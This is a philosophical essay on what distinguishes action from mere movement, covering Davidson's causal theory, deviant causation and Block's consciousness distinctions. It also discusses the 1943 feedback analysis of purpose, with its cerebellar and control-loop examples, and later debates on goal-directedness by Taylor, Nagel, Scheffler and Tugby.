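# Purpose, guidance and control without experience: from the 1943 feedback analysis to artificial agents

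## What separates acting from merely moving

The central question in the philosophy of action is how the things an agent does differ from the things that merely happen to it or inside it. An agent is anything that can act, which includes people, probably cats and perhaps machines. Most answers appeal to goals, causes or control. Several well-known ones never mention experience, the fact that it usually feels like something to be the one acting, and some philosophers think these accounts therefore leave out something that acting requires.

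A woman raises her arm to hail a taxi. Later, while she sleeps, a nurse lifts the same arm to fit a cuff around it. When she walks into a dark room, her pupils widen. She acts only in the first case. Her sleeping arm may follow the same path as before, but the nurse is the one lifting it. The pupils are a harder case, because nobody else moves them. Her own nervous system makes them widen, and this helps her by letting in more light. Yet widening her pupils is no more something she does than growing her hair is, so a movement can have an inner cause and a useful result without being an action.

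Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. On the common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out, some risings of an arm are actions and others are not, and the task is to find the extra factor. Some philosophers reject this task, denying that an action is a movement plus a separable ingredient, and expect any attempt to build actions out of simpler parts to fail.

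Grammar does little to identify actions. Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, points out that "I contracted malaria" has the same form as "I danced". The verb "do" doesn't pick out agents either. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, remarks that hogweed gives people a nasty rash, so there is a good sense in which hogweed does things.

### Three grades of behaviour

Discussions of the subject often confuse three grades of behaviour. The lowest is goal-directed behaviour, which tends towards an end state and is corrected by some process when something disturbs it. This doesn't require anyone to act. Central heating with a thermostat is goal-directed, and the widening of the pupil is too, since the pupil narrows again if someone shines a torch at it, but neither belongs to the higher grades. The second grade is action, which is something an agent does rather than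 something that merely happens to it or in it. The third is intentional action, which carries out an intention or plan of the agent, though theories differ on what this takes. Hailing the taxi belongs to all three grades.

The difference between action and intentional action is easier to miss. Davidson's example is spilling a cup of coffee. If he does it on purpose, the action is intentional. If he empties the cup on purpose, believing it holds tea, spilling the coffee is still something he does, but he doesn't do it intentionally. If someone jiggles his hand, people may still say that he spilled the coffee, though it is not his action. Mistakes are also actions that are not intentional. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, because to misread is to fail at what one was trying to do, but misreading is still reading, and the reader does it.

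Davidson accounts for these cases by allowing one event to have many descriptions. A person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under at least one of them. He emptied the cup intentionally, and that was the same event as spilling the coffee, so the spilling was his action too. When someone else jiggles his hand, what happens is not intentional under any description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the approach that Davidson shares with Elizabeth Anscombe the standard conception, which explains action in general in terms of intentional action.

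Whether that order is right is one of the main disagreements in the field. Ants building a nest seem to act in a way that a fire burning a log does not. If ants have no intentions, the standard conception cannot count them as agents, and Davidson held that only creatures with language have the attitudes it requires. His defenders can reply that he described one central kind of agency and left room for simpler kinds. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, thinks that starting from human intentional action still does harm, because philosophers who do so find it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency.

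Whether a theory of action succeeds therefore depends largely on what it is supposed to explain. *What is a theory of intentional action?* (Speaks, 2009) lists five candidates, including actions done for a reason, actions that the agent does self-consciously and deliberately, and movements that the agent guides. A spider guides its movements but does not act self-consciously and deliberately, and Speaks is only tentative about whether it meets the other criteria. A theory can fail at one grade and still be right at another. An analysis in terms of correction towards a goal may be exactly right for pupils and thermostats but wrong for action, since it would count the widening of the woman's pupils as something she does. Similarly, an account of planning may fit the taxi but not apply to the spider.

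### Davidson's causal theory

The most widely accepted account of intentional action is the causal theory, which Davidson introduced in a 1963 paper. He argued that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge, towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that his action is of that kind. Davidson called this pair the primary reason. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action under different descriptions, but his reason explains only why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler.

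Davidson's second thesis was that the primary reason causes the action. Many of his contemporaries, influenced by Wittgenstein, denied this. They held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into an intelligible pattern, as when an observer learns that a driver's raised arm was a signal, and that this has nothing to do with causes. Davidson accepted the pattern but argued that it was not enough, because a person can have a reason for doing something and do it for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believing that Gus can supply either. Both desires make sense of the trip, but suppose that he went for the haircut and not the soda. According to Davidson, this is true because the desire for a haircut, together with the belief that Gus could provide one,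 caused him to go, and the desire for soda did not.

Some opponents of the causal theory appeal instead to what Larry would have done in different circumstances. He would still have gone if Gus had run out of soda, but would have stayed at home if he had not needed a haircut. These opponents take such facts to rest on the goal-directed structure of what he did, not on causes in his mind. The causal theorist will want to know what that structure consists in if no state of Larry's causes what he does.

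A causal theory of action must also specify which mental states do the causing. Davidson began with desires and beliefs alone. By 1978 he thought that intending is a separate state, since someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never take a step towards it. Most later causal theorists put an intention between the reason and the movement. A person may spend months wanting clean teeth and believing that a dentist is the way to get them before he forms the intention to go. With that addition, the theory is roughly that an action is an event that the agent's reasons or intention cause in the right way.

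Motor representations, and not only intentions, may separate acting from merely moving. The nervous system uses these representations to prepare and monitor small movements such as reaching and grasping. Butterfill's lecture notes *Motor Representation and The Problem of Action* consider replacing intentions with motor representations in the account of action. An intention achieves nothing in bodily action without them, and Butterfill finds no published argument for giving intentions priority. He concludes that, as things stand, philosophers should accept both solutions or neither. The difficulty for his proposal is explaining why a motor representation would make a movement the person's own doing if a signal to the pupil does not.

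### Deviant causation

The theory's best-known problem, which Davidson himself presented in a 1973 paper, is what counts as causing a movement "in the right way". A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They have caused exactly the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he lost his grip rather than letting the man go.

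Philosophers call this deviant causation. An intention, or a set of reasons, causes the result it favours, but in such a way that the result is not the agent's action. Adding more mental states does not obviously help. Davidson considered requiring that the climber's want and belief first cause a further want, to loosen his hold. But that want could also cause the loosening by unnerving him, so the account would still have to say how the want must lead to the loosening. Davidson despaired of spelling out how reasons must cause an action for it to be intentional, and in 1978 he called his own account of acting with an intention "incomplete and unsatisfactory". He never withdrew the claim that reasons are causes, but he gave up hope of using it to define intentional action.

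Others have kept trying, some by requiring that the intention cause the movement immediately, with no attack of nerves in between. Others propose that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances. Someone letting go of a rope on purpose would move his fingers differently if the rope were sticky, whereas the unnerved climber's hand would open just as it did. Harry Frankfurt concluded, more radically, that philosophers should look less at what comes before a movement and more at what the agent is doing while it happens.

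The climber may vividly feel the rope sliding through his hands, and his own terror, yet the loosening of his grip is not an action. So a rich experience of one's own moving body is not enough for action. The causal formula doesn't settle whether action requires any experience at all, because it refers only to reasons, intentions and causes and leaves open whether there is anything it is like to have them.

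### Experience, access and knowing what one is doing

The word "consciousness" has several meanings, and arguments about action go wrong when an author shifts between them. A system has phenomenal consciousness, or experience, when there is something it is like for it to be in a state. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, admits that he cannot define it without circularity and instead gives examples such as seeing, hearing, tasting and being in pain. He contrasts it with what he calls access-consciousness, which a state has when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of the three, so that chimpanzees can qualify.

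Brain damage suggests how experience and access to information might occur separately. People with injuries to the primary visual cortex often have a blind region in their field of view. Some of these patients have blindsight: when shown a line in that region, they say they see nothing, but when pressed to guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, they are reliably right. If we take them at their word, they have no experience of the line. They also have very little access to it, since they do not use the information until someone makes them guess. Block therefore imagines a patient with "superblindsight", who learns to prompt himself. This patient simply comes to know that there is a line, as he might think of the answer to a problem. He can reason from that knowledge and act on it, so he has access without visual experience of the line. For the reverse, Block describes an animal that still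 has experiences after an injury has destroyed its capacity for reasoning and rational control.

Superblindsight does not seem to occur, and Block claims only that both cases are conceivable. He also grants that his view of experience as distinct from any functional role is controversial; a philosopher who identifies experience with access will think the first case is impossible. But the two concepts still differ, and the difference matters especially for action, because Block defines access partly as readiness for the rational control of action. Showing that agents must have information available in this way does not by itself show that they must experience anything.

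Awareness of what one is doing is a separate matter. Davidson describes a man who tries to make ten carbon copies as he writes. The man may be making all ten intentionally without knowing that he is; he knows only that he is trying. Davidson still thought that an agent must know what he is doing under some description, and this man knows that he is writing. Anscombe was interested in a related kind of knowledge, which agents have of their own actions without observing themselves. This knowledge concerns the action, and a person can have experience without it. A driver deep in conversation may see the road and feel the wheel the whole way and still not realise that she has taken the wrong exit. When experimenters report that people did something "without awareness", they may mean that those people had no experience of a stimulus, could not report it, or did not know what they were doing.

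### Why leave experience out?

One motive for defining action without reference to experience comes from causal explanation. A theorist who wants to know why an arm rose needs states that could have made it rise, and goals, intentions and corrections seem suitable. It is much harder to establish what experience contributes. Block wrote his paper to expose a flaw in one argument that experience makes information usable. The argument infers this from blindsight patients, who have no experience of the stimulus and cannot put the information to rational use. Since the patients also lack access to the information, the missing access alone could explain the failure. Block allowed that the missing experience might be responsible for the missing access, but objected that the argument assumes this. A theorist may prefer to state the conditions for action in terms that do not depend on settling the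 question.

Animals supply another motive for leaving experience out of the definition of acting. A spider's walking seems different from its being blown along by the wind, and an observer can tell them apart without first settling whether spiders have experiences. Much the same is true of machines. Engineers and biologists already speak of control in systems that have goal states and processes that drive the system towards them. Shepherd uses the term similarly but insists that such a system may not be an agent. If the definition of acting included experience, nobody could say whether a machine acts without first settling whether it has an inner life. That would be inconvenient, but it isn't evidence that the definition is wrong.

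Four accounts of what separates acting from merely moving do not appeal to experience. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow analysed purpose as negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal produces changes that reduce the gap. In 1978 Frankfurt explained action by guidance, an agent's ability to adjust a movement as it happens, whether or not the agent uses that ability. Shepherd relies on control, the capacity to match behaviour, repeatedly and in varied circumstances, to a plan-state, a state of the agent that represents something as to be done and helps bring it about. Wayne Wu relies on selection for action, which settles which of many inputs will guide which of many possible responses. On the opposing view, acting requires experience, so a system without experience might move, and even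 correct its course towards a goal, without acting.

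## Purpose as negative feedback: the analysis of 1943

The earliest of these four accounts grew out of an attempt to shoot down aeroplanes. In September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, Wiener offered his help to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research. He and Bigelow then worked on an aiming device for anti-aircraft guns. A shell could be in flight for up to 20 seconds, according to *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with the historian Peter Galison (Najafi and Galison, 2003), so a gunner had to aim at where the plane was going to be. Wiener and Bigelow's device predicted this by extrapolating from the plane's recent path. Its predictions never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project "was not a success".

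An idea about human movement survived. Wiener (1948) recalls in *Cybernetics* that he and Bigelow came to regard feedback as "an extremely important factor in voluntary activity". His example is picking up a pencil. Hardly anyone knows which muscles this takes. A person decides to pick the pencil up, and the movement then reduces, stage by stage, the amount by which it is not yet picked up. Engineers knew that a mechanism like this can overcorrect and oscillate wildly, so if the hand worked the same way, it should be able to fail the same way. Wiener and Bigelow therefore asked Rosenblueth, then at Harvard Medical School, whether any illness makes patients overshoot when they reach for something and swing uncontrollably back and forth. He answered at once that purpose tremor does, and that it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement.

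Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set out the idea of purpose as negative feedback in a seven-page paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Wiener later described the paper as only "a statement of program" for experiments to come.

### Inputs and outputs

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object from outside, an approach they call behaviouristic. They contrast it with functional study, which investigates how the object works inside, and they deliberately leave internal organisation out. An output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that changes the object. Behaviour is any change in the object relative to its surroundings, so a stone rolling downhill behaves. The approach suited people who had been working on the predictor, because a gunner cannot question an enemy pilot or inspect his controls and can only observe the path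 of the plane.

Almost everything behaves in this sense, so the term is useful only if one can divide behaviour into kinds. Rosenblueth and colleagues divide it in steps, each splitting one of the classes from the step before.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A bird's soaring flight also counts as passive, because the bird exploits energy that remains outside it. Only active behaviour can be purposeful in this scheme, which has the odd consequence that a hawk soaring towards a distant field is not behaving purposefully unless it flaps its wings.

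Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has such a goal, while a roulette wheel is designed to have none. Clockmakers have a purpose and clocks run in an orderly way, but there is no final condition towards which a clock's movement tends. People use guns for definite purposes, but reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how a gun performs, since someone can also fire it at random. A maker's or user's purpose therefore doesn't make a machine purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful, and they reserve the engineers' word "servomechanism" for machines that, like the torpedo, are purposeful in themselves.

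Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. In a broad sense, feedback occurs whenever some of a machine's output returns to it as input. In positive feedback, the returned output has the same sign as the original signal, as in some electrical amplifiers, so it adds to the signal and corrects nothing. The relevant kind here is negative feedback, in which the object's distance from its goal at a given time controls what it does next. George Philbrick, who worked on gun control during the war, described this in 1945 when he wrote that in everyday tracking the error "serves as datum for its own annihilation". Mindell (1996) took the title of his history of control engineering, *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, from this description.

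A snake striking at a frog is an example of purposeful behaviour without feedback. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses probably have no time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before it is over, so nothing about the frog can alter the movement once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues put the strike in the same class as a machine that cannot sense light but that someone has set to run into a lamp.

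Behaviour with feedback is either predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, just as Wiener and Bigelow wanted their gun to aim ahead of its target. Predictions differ in order, depending on how much the animal or machine must foresee. The cat's prediction is first-order because it must foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a prediction of a still higher order.

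An animal's senses and nervous system both limit what it can predict. To predict, it must be able to sense differences in time and in at least one dimension of space. Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that a bloodhound following a trail makes no predictions, because the strength of a smell indicates only distance. Without reporting an experiment, they say that rats and dogs probably cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions regardless of what they can sense, and suggest that this may be part of what distinguishes humans from other mammals.

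Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow do not claim that theirs is the only way to classify behaviour. One could instead classify it by whether output is proportional to input, for instance, and they admit that each of their own divisions arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and lumps everything else together. They prefer their scheme partly because it isolates prediction, which they hoped would suggest increasingly complex tests of what organisms can do, and partly because it makes room for purpose, a concept scientists had largely given up. On their account, scientists distrusted purpose because they associated it with final causes, in which a later event somehow brings about an earlier one. A homing torpedo does not need a later event to cause an earlier one. Its present distance from the target controls its rudder at every moment, and the process may be completely deterministic.

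### How a correcting loop can fail

Rosenblueth and colleagues use no mathematics, but simple arithmetic shows how negative feedback reaches a goal and how it can miss. Suppose a hand is 8 centimetres to the right of a glass, and each correction removes a fixed fraction *k* of the error. Each correction then multiplies the error by (1 − *k*). If *k* is greater than 1, the correction is larger than the error, and the hand passes to the other side of the glass, where the table shows the error as a negative number.

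| | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After one correction | 4 | −4 | −12 |
| After two | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| After three | 1 | −1 | −27 |

At *k* = 0.5 the hand moves steadily closer to the glass. At *k* = 1.5 it overshoots each time, but by less and less, so it still gets there. At *k* = 2.5 every correction is in the right direction but overshoots so far that the hand ends up further from the glass than before. At the boundary, *k* = 2, the hand would swing forever between 8 centimetres on one side and 8 centimetres on the other. In *Analyzing System Behavior*, a lecture to engineering students at MIT, Hartz (2019) derives the same three patterns for a robot that drives to a set distance from a wall.

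Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers towards a moving light, with its path controlled by the light's direction and intensity. If the machine seriously overshoots when the light moves, it receives an even stronger stimulus that turns it the other way. If it overshoots again, its swings grow and it misses the light. The researchers found this strikingly similar to what happens to a patient with a damaged cerebellum. He shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. They tentatively suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

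Their diagnosis is that the feedback is inadequately damped, and so becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation, not simply that the corrections are too strong. Damping takes energy out of a swing, as a shock absorber does in a car. A real arm has momentum, and signals take time to travel from the arm to the brain and back. If the hand is swinging fast enough, a correction meant to pull it back from the right may arrive when it is already moving left, and push it further left. The feedback that should have been negative is then positive. The arithmetic above leaves out damping, momentum and delay, so only the strength of the correction can make it fail.

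Adding a delay brings the arithmetic closer to the real case. If *k* = 1, each correction equals the reported error, and a single correction would put the hand on the glass if the report were current. But suppose each report is one step old and the hand has been 8 centimetres off for two steps. Its error then goes to 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and 8, and it never settles. The hand reaches the glass at the first correction, then moves away because it is still responding to the old error. Hartz finds that a controller with this delay responds fastest when it corrects only a quarter of the reported error at each step.

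Recent studies of cerebellar patients suggest that their problem is delay more than overcorrection. In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve reaching* (2020), Zimmet, Cao and colleagues asked 11 patients and 11 healthy people of similar age to keep a cursor on a dot that moved unpredictably. The patients corrected their errors about as strongly as the healthy people did, but lagged further behind. The researchers could model the difference by including an internal predictor, which makes up for sensory delay, for the healthy people but not for the patients. In *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* (2025), a preprint on 17 patients and 18 others, Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues estimated that feedback took 144 milliseconds in the patients and 123 in the comparison group. The patients' corrections were also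 about a quarter weaker. When the researchers simulated patients with corrections of normal strength, tracking became slightly worse, so the weakness may be a way of coping with the delay.

The 1943 proposal therefore holds up in part. A feedback loop can fail in the way Rosenblueth and colleagues described, and damage to the cerebellum does upset the loop's timing. But patients with this damage can still use feedback, and much of their trouble seems to come from prediction and from movements they plan before feedback about any error arrives. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the patients' planned responses had an extra delay of 60 milliseconds, about three times the extra delay in their feedback.

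### Purpose without feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". In the same paragraph, they introduce a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, which includes the snake's strike.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow try to reconcile the snake's strike with their claim that purposeful behavior requires negative feedback by saying that reaching a goal takes signals from the goal "at some time". The snake must see the frog before it strikes, even if it gets no report during the strike. But this stretches the meaning of negative feedback, which they have just explained as control by the present margin of error. The snake uses information about the frog to launch its strike, but no error in the strike is fed back to correct it. If any earlier signal counts as feedback, the definition no longer requires a loop.

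The machine that cannot detect light is harder to accommodate. It receives no signal from the lamp, and only the person who set it needed to know where the lamp was. It is hard to see how this machine differs from a gun aimed at the lamp, and Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that a gun's performance is purposeful.

The most consistent reading of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" relies on its closing pages, which restrict the word "teleological" to purposeful reactions controlled by the error. Negative feedback then defines teleological behaviour, while purposeful behaviour is a wider class with a vaguer definition. This reading keeps the snake's strike purposeful, which seems right, since few things an animal does look more purposeful than striking at prey. But it also means that negative feedback explains only how some purposeful behaviour stays on course, not purpose in general.

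### Where the idea of purpose comes from

Rosenblueth and colleagues appeal to experience once, to defend their definition of purpose. They concede that the words "may be interpreted" make the definition so loose that it might seem useless. (The philosopher Richard Taylor pressed this objection in 1950, and Rosenblueth and Wiener replied.) But they argue that we cannot avoid recognising purposes, because the basis of the concept is "the awareness of 'voluntary activity'". When we decide to drink from a glass, we select that purpose, not the order in which particular muscles contract, and then "the reaction follows automatically". They take this to explain why physiologists had made so little progress with voluntary movement. An experimenter who applies a current to the motor region of the brain activates the pathways to the muscles but does not set off a purpose.

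The definition of purposeful behaviour in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not include awareness, and neither the torpedo nor the amoeba needs any to qualify. The paper also calls the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact", although its method leaves out internal organisation and so could not discover such a fact.

The passage is consistent if we separate the origin of a concept from the conditions for applying it. People presumably got the idea of heat from feeling warm, but an iron bar can be hot without feeling anything. Similarly, people might get the idea of purpose from being aware of their own voluntary acts, and then find that movement directed to a final condition also occurs without awareness. Rosenblueth and colleagues do not give this argument, and someone who thinks that acting requires experience can resist it. Perhaps in voluntary activity we are aware not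 just of a movement that tends towards a goal but of making it do so, and the torpedo has only the movement.

Wiener's later account of picking up a pencil gives experience an equally small role in the feedback loop itself. The nervous system must receive a report of the remaining error, he writes, but the report may be "conscious or unconscious", and the part of the action that closes the gap "is not in full consciousness". He illustrates the need for this report with patients whose syphilis has damaged the nerves that signal the position of their limbs. Their muscles are strong, but they must watch their legs to walk, using sight to partly replace the lost signals, and they fall over if blindfolded.

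### Machines, organisms and intention

Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that the same behaviouristic analysis applies to machines and living things, however complex the behaviour. They hold that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in both, though narrower classes may belong to only one. For example, no machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and no known organism rolled on wheels. They allow that machines and living things might one day require different methods of study, if someone found a quality that all members of one group had and the other group lacked, but no such difference had appeared "so far".

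A machine and an organism can belong to the same class of behaviour and have almost nothing in common inside. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow write that functional study reveals deep differences between the two. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, while machines are mostly metal. A television receiver of the time scanned an image point by point, about 20 million times a second, whereas a human eye takes in the whole scene at once through about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods.

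"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not claim to analyse intention, and the word does not appear in it, though later readers have often supplied it. Pickering describes the analysis as running from servomechanisms to "intentional action in general", and in the interview Galison says that Wiener soon came to think of intention as nothing more than feedback. That may be true of Wiener's later ambitions, but the 1943 argument is narrower. According to the paper, a person performing a voluntary act selects a purpose, which the body then carries out automatically. The paper does not explain how the person selects a purpose or what makes that purpose hers.

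The classification also does not distinguish acting from merely moving, and was not designed to. It puts a woman's pupils widening in the same class as her hailing a taxi, because both are active, purposeful and governed by feedback.

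## Objections to the feedback analysis, and attempts to repair it

Taylor (1950) attacked the 1943 paper at length in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, published in the same journal, *Philosophy of Science*. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he had objected emphatically to nearly everything they wrote.

Taylor thought the definitions admit almost anything. If behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then a motionless boulder behaves whenever sheep walk past it. The definition of purpose is nearly as broad. A pendulum set swinging by a gust of wind always ends up hanging straight down, which looks like a final condition towards which its movement tends. The 1943 classification partly answers this objection, since only an object that supplies its own energy can be purposeful, and the pendulum gets its energy from the wind. But Rosenblueth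 and Wiener seem not to have insisted on this requirement in 1950. According to Tugby, in *Teleology*, they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples of goal-directed things, and a compass needle doesn't supply its own energy either.

Taylor also argued that nobody can pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. When a torpedo reaches a ship, the ship sinks, the torpedo blows up and the fish nearby die. The torpedo's movements led to all three, and C. A. Mace had argued in 1935 that one could plausibly call any actual result of such a process its goal. Perhaps we choose the sinking only because we know that navies use torpedoes to sink ships.

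Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with an example that *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, quotes at its start. A car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. They evidently thought it makes none. If the car swerves whenever the man does, a bystander has the same evidence about its goal in both cases.

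This is a good reason to treat the two cars alike, but it does not answer Taylor. The example starts by stating the car's purpose, so it cannot show how the bystander would have found it out. A driver who only wanted to frighten the man might steer the same way until the last second. Rosenblueth and Wiener argued more convincingly that a machine's goal cannot simply be whatever its maker wanted. Someone might build a weapon that, contrary to his intentions, persistently hunts down innocent people, and its goal would then differ from his. Taylor could accept this and still ask why killing those people, of all the things the weapon brings about, is its goal.

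In a rejoinder, Taylor conceded that he should have given an account of his own, and he offered one based on belief and desire. On this account, an agent behaves purposefully when it wants something and believes that its behavior will help bring it about. A footnote allows the belief to be tacit, so the agent need not be conscious of it. When a chair collapses under a man, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor said much the same of desire.

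So Taylor does not require an agent to experience the belief or desire behind its action. The footnote doesn't show that something with no experience at all could have beliefs, since the man in the chair presumably has other experiences. But Taylor's complaint about machines is that they lack beliefs and desires, so anyone who thinks a machine could have tacit ones could accept his whole account and still call the machine purposeful.

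### The mouse that never comes

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal, which is a problem when there is no goal object to send them. Taylor raised this problem in his rejoinder, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler later developed it with cases that Tugby (2024) discusses in *The property of goal-directedness*. In one, a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but no mouse is controlling its behaviour. Tugby adds the case of scientists who search for a chemical element that does not exist. A missile that follows a decoy and misses its target fits the analysis more easily, because the target exists and may have been sending signals until the decoy appeared.

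One could drop the requirement that the behaviour reach its goal, or that the goal exist. Scheffler saw that this creates a second problem, which he called the difficulty of multiple goals. If the cat need not catch anything, what makes its crouching an attempt to catch a mouse rather than a bird, when it is consistent with either? This resembles Taylor's worry about the torpedo, except that the cat has no designer or user whose purposes could determine which goal it has.

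This problem concerns what determines a goal as well as what evidence we have for it. Tugby imagines his baby son crying at night while both parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, a cuddle or to play. We would like to say that he wanted a particular one of these, even though nobody came to find out. But if goals consist in patterns of behaviour, and his behaviour fits all three, it is hard to see what could make one of them his goal.

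### Persistence, plasticity and independence

Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, in 1961, tried to state exactly which patterns of behaviour make a system goal-directed. They relied on behaviour being plastic, meaning that it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, meaning that the system compensates for disturbances along the way. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts an example of Sommerhoff's. If a rat has learned its way through a maze to some food, and the maze is then flooded, the rat will swim from the entrance to the food. It has never made those movements in the maze before, so a list of the movements it learned would not describe what it is doing.

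Nagel gave a more formal definition, which Tugby reconstructs. A system is in some state *G*, and several variables describe its parts. A primary variation is a change in one variable that would take the system out of *G* if the others stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards *G* if, when such a change occurs, other variables change in a way that keeps it in *G* or brings it back. For example, a resting body produces 100 watts of heat and loses 100 watts. A cold wind raises the loss to 130 watts. This is a primary variation, because the body would cool if nothing else changed. Shivering then raises production to 130 watts, and the temperature holds. Nagel deliberately left purposes out of the definition. He thought scientists could in principle replace talk of goals with talk of mechanisms.

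The definition so far, however, also covers a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back whenever it is pushed up any side. Nagel therefore required the variables to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given time must not determine the value of another at that time. The body meets this condition because it can lose heat at 130 watts while producing heat at 130 watts, at 100 watts, or not at all.

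Nagel's own example is James Watt's governor for the steam engine. The engine turns a shaft with two metal balls on arms. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. If you disconnect the governor, the engine can run at any speed, whatever the spread of the arms. The ball in the bowl can't be separated from its restoring force in this way, because the shape of the bowl and the ball's distance from the bottom fix that force. The same is true of a pendulum, so Nagel's condition excludes both.

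Other theorists exclude pendulums and balls in bowls by requiring negative feedback, which Tugby thinks these systems clearly lack. This is less clear than he suggests. If the bowl is full of syrup, the ball might halve its distance from the bottom every second, just as a hand reaching for a glass can halve its error with every correction. The ball's distance from the bottom produces the force that reduces that distance. To exclude the ball, these theorists would have to add that feedback needs a separate channel, such as a nerve or a linkage. Taylor had included something similar in his paraphrase of the idea, in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it "indirectly". But Wimsatt (1970) observed, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, that critics had attacked the behaviourism of the 1943 analysis and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides accepted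 feedback itself "on more or less intuitive grounds".

Another option is to accept that the ball is goal-directed. Rosenblueth and Wiener, like Nagel, allowed plasticity and persistence to come in degrees, and the biologist Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock have more recently developed this idea. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), they warn against sorting things into two camps where little is gained by it. If goal-directedness is a matter of degree, the ball has a little, since it returns to the bottom only while it stays in the bowl, and a homing missile has much more, since it can follow its target through many changes of course. This seems tolerable for goal-directed behaviour, which was never supposed to require an agent, but it would be much harder to accept that the ball acts to a small degree.

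None of these options solves the problem of the cat, which has not reached a mouse by any route. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called theories of this kind "trial and success" theories, because they identify a system's goal from its successes.

### What the cat would have done

The obvious repair is to consider what the cat would have done if a mouse had come out. It would have chased the mouse, going round the furniture if necessary. Nagel himself sometimes wrote this way, as when he said that the kidneys would have adjusted their activity if there had been more water in the blood.

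Tugby shows how difficult it is to turn this into a definition. Suppose that if a mouse had appeared, the cat's owner would have put down some salmon at the same moment, and the cat would have gone for the salmon. Then it is false that the cat would have chased the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. Requiring the cat's psychology to stay the same between the mouse's appearance and the chase deals with this case, but not with a bird of prey that systematically misjudges its strike and so only ever wounds its victims. The bird aims to kill, but what it would do in other circumstances suggests that it aims to wound. One can also add the condition that nothing gets in the way. But a list of all possible obstacles would never end, and if an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from getting the mouse, the definition means only that the cat would get the mouse unless something stopped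 it.

The analysis also has trouble ruling out goals the cat does not have. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so by the same reasoning its crouching is an attempt to get cream. A defender could reply that if the mousehole were a metre to the left, the cat would crouch a metre to the left, whereas the location of the cream makes no difference to where it crouches. This seems a good answer to the cream objection, but it would not distinguish trying to get a mouse from trying to get a vole, or any other small thing that might run out of the hole.

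Tugby's deeper worry is that building the goal out of facts about what the cat would do gets the order of explanation backwards. Presumably the cat would chase a mouse because it is trying to catch one, so the goal explains those facts. He does not claim to have ruled out every version of the repair. He suggests instead that being directed towards a goal is a real power of certain systems, which no description of their behaviour in other terms can replace.

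### Powers's reference signal

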